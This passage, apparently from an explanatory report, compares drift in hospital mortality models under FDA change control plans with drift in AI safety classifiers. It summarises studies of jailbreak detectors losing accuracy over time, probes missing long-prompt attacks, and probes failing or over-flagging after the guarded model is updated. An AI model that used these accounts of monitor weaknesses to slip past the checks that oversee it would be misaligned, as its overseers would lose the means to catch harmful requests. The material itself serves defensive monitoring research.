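The company must first decide whether it needs a plan. IMDRF intends plans for changes that would otherwise require authorization, and a small shift in the intercept may not require it. A plan has to set limits on the change, for example an intercept between −0.5 and 0.5 and a slope between 0.8 and 1.2. The 2026 data require an intercept of about −0.2 if the slope is correct, which is well within these limits. A slope of 0.58, like the one in the Nanjing study, would be outside them, so the company could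 not use the plan to correct it.

The company also has to choose between one correction for all hospitals and a separate one for each. IMDRF allows both. A hospital with 50 deaths a year could estimate its own intercept only to within about 0.28, a factor of 1.3 in the odds. A shared correction may therefore be more accurate for such a hospital, unless the hospitals differ greatly.

By the end of January 2027, the company can know the outcome of every 2026 admission and estimate the correction. It must then test the correction on other patients, because a correction looks perfect on the patients used to estimate it. If it tests on admissions from January to March 2027, it can release the update in May, but the test will include only about 125 deaths, all among patients admitted in winter. If it tests on all 2027 admissions, it will have about 500 deaths but cannot release the update until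 February 2028. By then, the most recent patients used to estimate the correction will have been admitted 13 months earlier.

The company must also define a pass. Suppose it divides the number of actual deaths by the number of predicted deaths and tolerates anything from 0.8 to 1.25. It can apply these limits to the ratio itself, or require the ratio's whole 95% confidence interval to lie between them. The approximate chances of passing are:

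| Test period | What must lie between 0.8 and 1.25 | Well-calibrated update passes | Update that predicts a third too many deaths passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | The ratio | 99% | 24% |
| Three months | The whole interval | 41% | Under 1% |
| One year | The ratio | Over 99% | 7% |
| One year | The whole interval | Over 99% | Under 1% |

With the three-month test and the looser rule, about a quarter of these bad updates would reach patients. The stricter rule stops nearly all of them, but it also stops 59% of good updates. The hospitals would then keep using the old version, which predicts 20% too many deaths. The company could avoid this by requiring the update to be better calibrated than the old version on the same patients, instead of meeting a fixed standard.

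TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI and the IMDRF principles do not specify a test period or an acceptable error. The company proposes both, and the FDA reviews them as part of the plan.

A limit on the AUROC would do little to control this update, because recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients. If the company compares the new version's AUROC with the one in its original application, the update could fail because patients have become more alike, which can lower the AUROC whether or not the model is recalibrated.

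The version used for comparison matters more if the company also refits the trees. If each version's AUROC may be up to 0.01 lower than the previous version's, five updates could lower it by a total of 0.05. Under IMDRF's principle, updated software should continue to meet the performance requirements of the version that the regulator authorized, which would prevent such a gradual decline.

Recalibration also affects alerts. If the hospitals alert doctors at a predicted risk of 10%, patients whose risk was between 10% and 12% under the old version no longer trigger an alert. The company could accept this if it thinks doctors should act at 10%. It could instead lower the threshold to about 8.3%, but this would produce the same alerts as before recalibration. Item 15 of TRIPOD+AI, on thresholds, applies only to papers that develop a model, so a paper that tests and recalibrates an existing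 one could leave this choice unexplained.

If the company publishes its results, it should report the dates, the method of recalibration, the new intercept and slope, and the performance of the updated model. A reviewer who uses PROBAST+AI should object if the company tested the correction only on the patients whose data were used to estimate it, and could also object to the number of patients. PROBAST+AI does not include a specific question about whether three winter months can represent a whole year.

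### Performance in real use

The company tests each update before releasing it, but the data can also change between updates. MD+DI's *5 Guiding Principles for Predetermined Change Control Plans in MLMDs* describes joint principles from the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators. One principle they agreed on in 2021 is that it should be possible to monitor deployed models in real use. In their later principles on change control plans, they present the plans partly as a way to manage risks through monitoring and maintenance. IMDRF says a plan may include real-world monitoring but does not require it.

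The FDA's most recent work on the subject is a discussion paper on generative AI, published in August 2026. The agency requested comments on topics including monitoring devices after they reach the market (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

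For a mortality model, that exchange would work only if the company pooled data from many hospitals. With 600 predicted deaths a year, it would take nearly four months to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in the risk of death. A hospital with 60 predicted deaths a year would need about three years on its own.

Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence the FDA has in mind, from tests on past patients to randomised trials. One of them is shadow deployment, in which software runs on current patients without affecting their care. Doctors therefore can't distort the test by preventing deaths that the model predicts, but this is true only for the first version. When a company tests a recalibrated version this way, doctors are still acting on the old version's predictions.

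The discussion paper does not set policy, and comments on it are due by 19 October 2026 (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Any rules that follow might not apply to a model that outputs only a probability of death, because such a model is not generative. More guidance on AI is likely, since it is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

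### How well researchers follow the standards

Moons and colleagues cite a series of reviews that found most studies of AI-based prediction models were badly conducted and reported. Common faults were small samples, overfitting and inadequate measurement of performance. There are so many studies that checking them is difficult. Collins and colleagues count at least 731 studies of COVID-19 prediction models from the first 12 months of the pandemic.

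Poor reporting can prevent reviewers from using the newer tool, PROBAST+AI. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review of models that predict a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the original 2019 version of PROBAST, partly because many of the studies did not report their calibration, thresholds, tuning or safeguards against leakage. With PROBAST+AI, the ratings would mostly have reflected this missing information instead of proven bias.

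Reviewers also apply the tool differently. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, another 2026 review, rated an area as having a high risk of bias after a single "no" or "probably no", and gave a low overall rating only to studies with a low risk in all four areas. Moons and colleagues leave more room for judgement, since a "no" does not automatically decide the rating. If a sound study had an independent 5% chance of a "no" on each of the 18 questions about testing, about 60% of sound studies would miss a low rating under the stricter rule. Two reviews could therefore report very different shares of biased studies even if they assessed the same studies.

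*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) introduces a system for scoring how completely papers follow the checklist, which may make it easier for researchers to compare reporting across medical fields.

Neither Collins and colleagues nor Moons and colleagues give the share of published models that researchers have tested on later patients. The 2021 review of attempts to correct the effects of temporal shift gives a partial indication. About one in four of the studies it covered did not measure how drift affected calibration, even though drift was their subject.

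Under an authorized change control plan, a company with a device on the market tests each update against its own criteria and has to inform users of changes as the plan provides. The plan does not guarantee that the company will publish how accurate the model has been from year to year.

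## Safety classifiers on AI systems and the standards for checking them

Companies that run chatbots also rely on prediction models that may lose accuracy over time. A safety classifier estimates whether a user's request or a language model's answer is harmful, so the company can block or review it. Some safety classifiers are themselves language models that take the text as input. A probe instead uses the activations of the language model it monitors, which are the numbers that model computes as it processes the text. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed these numbers.

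Many probes are linear. If a prompt has n tokens (words or parts of words) and x<sub>j</sub> is the list of activations at token j, a common version is

$$\text{score}=b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w\cdot x_j$$

The probe flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold T. It is the same kind of model as a hospital's logistic regression, but with different inputs. Its detection rate is the share of harmful prompts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags.

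After a company deploys a safety classifier, ordinary users may ask different things, misusers may try different things, and the guarded model itself may change. Changes in what people send are mostly covariate or label shift, because a given text stays harmful or harmless. A new version of the guarded model can cause concept shift for a probe, because the same prompt now produces different activations and the relation between activations and harm can change. A classifier that reads only the text of requests is unaffected by the new version.

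### Ten months of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Of the studies described here, only this one follows calendar time, and it does so partly by simulation. The harmless prompts came from dated conversations, and about 900 of the jailbreaks came from dated online posts. The researchers simulated the other 3,000 jailbreaks by drawing ten texts a day from 74 on a website, based on users' votes, and adding a harmful request to each.

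Their main detector was a three-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to recognise jailbreaks. When they trained it only on the first month and held false alarms at 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. It detected 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole test period, and weekly retraining raised that rate to 99.7%.

Retraining normally requires someone to label the new prompts. Piet and colleagues also tried self-training, in which the detector labels each week's prompts and then trains on its own labels. This worked as well as true labels for the main detector, but not for two cheaper ones. The table shows detection rates with false alarms at 1%:

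| Detector | Never retrained | Weekly, true labels | Weekly, own labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main detector, all weights trained | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Smaller language model, all weights trained | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Main detector's language model, frozen, with a trained classification head | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

A classification head is a small model that reads the language model's final activations. Such heads are often linear, so the last row is the study's closest example of a linear model. Without retraining, the classification head missed 3.6% of jailbreaks, while the main detector missed 2.0%. Piet and colleagues conclude that the detectors that need less compute are less robust to drift. However, they do not report how each detector performed on unseen prompts from the first month, so these detectors may have been less accurate from the start. The main detector's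 98.0% detection rate also has a margin of two percentage points, and the other two detectors' results come from single runs. With true labels every week, the frozen model was as accurate as the fully trained one.

Self-training can also make a detector worse. When the main detector started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, it caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate without retraining, 97.5% with weekly self-training, and 96.3% with self-training every two months. A detector that starts with too little data labels some jailbreaks as harmless and then trains on those wrong labels.

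The simulation probably overstates how well self-training would work in practice. Each of the 74 texts appears about 40 times on average, so a detector that recognises a new text once can label dozens of later copies correctly. Piet and colleagues also tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak absent from the dataset. Counting only prompts that had produced a harmful answer, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A separate monitor, which classifies a prompt by the answers it produces, caught 51% and 79%. This monitor was less accurate than the self-trained detector on the original dataset, but its accuracy did not decline over the ten months.

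In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) simulated new kinds of misuse by leaving ten categories of harm out of training and then introducing them as separate campaigns. Their method uses a classifier's internal activations to estimate when the classifier is likely to be wrong, and corrects those decisions without retraining it. The method detected all ten campaigns in one test, and most episodes of drift needed no change to the classifier itself. The campaigns simulate a shift in subject matter rather than change over time, and real misusers may not keep to separate categories.

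### Linear and flexible probes on longer prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared linear and flexible probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google uses on its Gemini models. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. The test data therefore differed from the training data in length and format, rather than through change over time.

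An attention probe is a flexible model that learns which tokens to give more weight. The rolling attention probe does this within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score from any window. The moving-average probe is linear, but uses the highest value of a running average instead of the average over the whole prompt.

| Probe | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks | Missed: known jailbreaks | False alarms: long ordinary prompts | False alarms: harmless security conversations |
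| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

The plain linear probe and the attention probe both missed almost every long attack, while the moving-average probe, which is also linear, caught nearly all of them. For long prompts, how a probe combines its scores across tokens therefore mattered more than whether it was linear. With a plain average, 100 harmful tokens that each score 9 points above the rest raise the score of a 900,000-token prompt by only 0.001.

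Flexibility helped avoid false alarms. The moving-average probe flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security, while the rolling attention probe flagged about one in nine and missed only slightly more long attacks. Overall, the rolling attention probe had less than half the plain linear probe's error, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. It beat both linear probes in every bootstrap comparison. The differences among the best flexible probes were within the margin of error.

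Another solution was to train on long prompts as well. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but cost 22 times as much to train. No probe did best on every kind of input, so a company that expects mostly short prompts could reasonably choose a different probe from a company whose users upload whole code repositories.

### When the guarded model changes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two language models, changed the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes again. The probes looked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that a model should refuse. Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, while fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. The 2,520 results, covering several layers and repeated training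 runs, were:

| Change to the guarded model | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | −0.037 to −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests made ordinary probes less accurate, while quantization alone had no comparable effect.

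The detection rate at a low false-alarm rate can fall much more than the AUROC. For the probes for detecting harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, while the median detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by 10 percentage points. Newly trained probes recovered most of the loss, so most of the information was still in the activations, but the old probes used the wrong direction to extract it.

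By contrast, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that probes still worked after much heavier training. Tsatsos trained linear probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: a chat model, and a reasoning model trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts from the same collection as the probes' training data, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other collections.

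The choice of task may explain part of the disagreement. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that use the same alarming words. Duan used XSTest for only one of the four kinds of probe, the kind that detects requests a model should refuse. That kind was the most stable. Its AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 8% of the tests, compared with 57% for the probes that detect personal information. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports clear losses on XSTest too, so the choice of task cannot be the whole explanation.

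*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) added artificial noise and rotations to a safety classifier's inputs instead of updating a real model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe a simulation of this kind in which the AUROC fell to chance level while the classifier's confidence stayed high. The simulation is better treated as a stress test than as an estimate of a normal update's effect, since Tsatsos found large rotations with almost no loss of AUROC.

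Duan, Tsatsos, and Shire and Kim used only linear probes, so their studies do not show whether a flexible probe would lose more accuracy when the guarded model changes.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A company that uses a probe needs both its ranking of prompts and its threshold to keep working after the language model is updated. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the false-alarm rate after 16 public updates of language models. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 comparisons. In the first of two phases, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second, it doubled in two of nine and at least halved in one. The phases used different kinds of update and different prompt formats, so the results do not show which kinds of update are safer.

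In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service with a million harmless prompts a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Yet the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, and none of them would have been a concern under Duan's criteria.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations from their old average. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If the update changes the average to m and the standard deviation to s, the new false-alarm rate is

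$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.33-m}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If every score rises by 1.3, the rate becomes about 15%. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC do not change. A smaller rise of 0.5 gives 3.4%, or 6.4% if the scores also become 20% more spread out.

Shire and Kim's model also uses only the average and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. It matched the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests, including 17 of the 22 where the rate had moved. They turned this idea into a check that needs no new labels. The check runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimates the false-alarm rate from their scores. In the first phase, across all layers, it flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and cleared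 90% of the others. A rule based on the AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores flagged more of these cases than the check did but cleared only 54% of the others.

The same prompts can be used to reset the threshold. In the first phase, choosing a new threshold from the prompts' scores on the updated model brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Like changing the intercept of a hospital model, this cannot restore a lost ability to rank cases, which here means scoring harmful prompts above harmless ones. After the fine-tuning that Duan tested, a new threshold would bring the false-alarm rate back to 1%, but the probe would still detect fewer harmful prompts than before.

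Duan's repair targets the ranking. It compares the old and new models' activations on the same unlabelled prompts and learns a correction that makes the new activations resemble the old ones. It succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, but the criterion was lenient. According to Shire and Kim, recovering half of the lost AUROC was enough. When they applied a similar correction, one version left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. A company that uses this repair should therefore also choose a new threshold.

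A threshold may need to change even if the model has not. Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of harmful prompts in another collection. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and on the reasoning models the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them. A company that re-tests a probe only on everyday requests could miss these false alarms, because the original probes flagged at most 3% of everyday requests.

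### What laws and guidance require

The EU AI Act places many of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires providers to monitor how their systems perform after release. Neither article specifies how much accuracy a system may lose.

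The EU has postponed some of these duties through an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *digital omnibus on ai*. The new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, a date also given in AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers apply from 2 August 2028. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it will probably have little effect before those dates because the postponed sections also define which systems are high-risk.

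A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so Article 15 would apply to its safety classifier mainly when a company builds the chatbot into a high-risk product.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations monitor AI systems in use, but lets them choose the measures and limits. AI 800-4 (NIST, 2026) reports on current practice, based on three workshops and a literature review. It sorts monitoring into categories, lists gaps and open questions, and notes repeated calls for more guidance on methods. NIST describes monitoring after deployment as crucial for confident adoption, but the report is meant to guide research and does not set a standard for safety classifiers.

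Developers could set their own limits. Kramár and colleagues note that monitors are now standard on the most capable models, citing system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's capabilities and safeguards. They explain how they chose thresholds before testing their probes, but they do not commit Google to re-testing the probes whenever Gemini changes or say how large a decline would require retraining.

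The measurable limits come from research papers, which bind nobody:

| Document | What it asks for or measures | Limit on decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate and consistent accuracy, stated to users | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | A system for monitoring performance after release | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Monitoring of systems in use | None |
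| NIST, AI 800-4 | Challenges in monitoring | None |
| Duan | Ranking after an update | AUROC falls by 0.05, or to below 0.70 |
| Shire and Kim | False alarms at the old threshold | Rate doubles or halves |

Duan recommends re-testing probes by default after any fine-tuning. The results from Shire and Kim suggest that the test should include the false-alarm rate, because a probe can meet both of Duan's limits while flagging 15 times as many harmless prompts as intended.

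### How this differs from medicine

People who misuse a chatbot look for prompts that its classifier misses, whereas patients do not change their symptoms to mislead a mortality model. Past accuracy is therefore a weaker guide to future accuracy for a safety classifier than for a mortality model, as the self-trained detector's poor results on unfamiliar jailbreaks show.

True labels are also harder to get. A hospital learns which patients died whether or not its model flagged them, but a chatbot company doesn't know if an unflagged prompt was harmful unless someone reads it. If staff review only flagged prompts, they can count false alarms but not the harmful prompts the classifier missed. They could look for those in a random sample of unflagged prompts, but this would be slow. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 5% of those, reviewers would have to read about 20,000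 prompts to find one that it missed.

The AI models that safety classifiers guard also change faster than most hospital models. Each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months. The model that a probe guards could therefore change several times between two updates of a heart-surgery score.

A company that updates its own AI model can test how the update affects its safety probe before release, whereas a hospital cannot test its prediction model on next year's patients in advance. The company can run stored prompts through the new version and compare the results with limits set in advance, much as a medical device company does under a change control plan. A thousand harmless prompts are enough to detect a large change in the false-alarm rate, since a rate of 1% would produce about 10 flags and a rate of 15% about 150. Stored harmful prompts can show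 whether the probe still detects known kinds of misuse, but not whether it will detect new ones.
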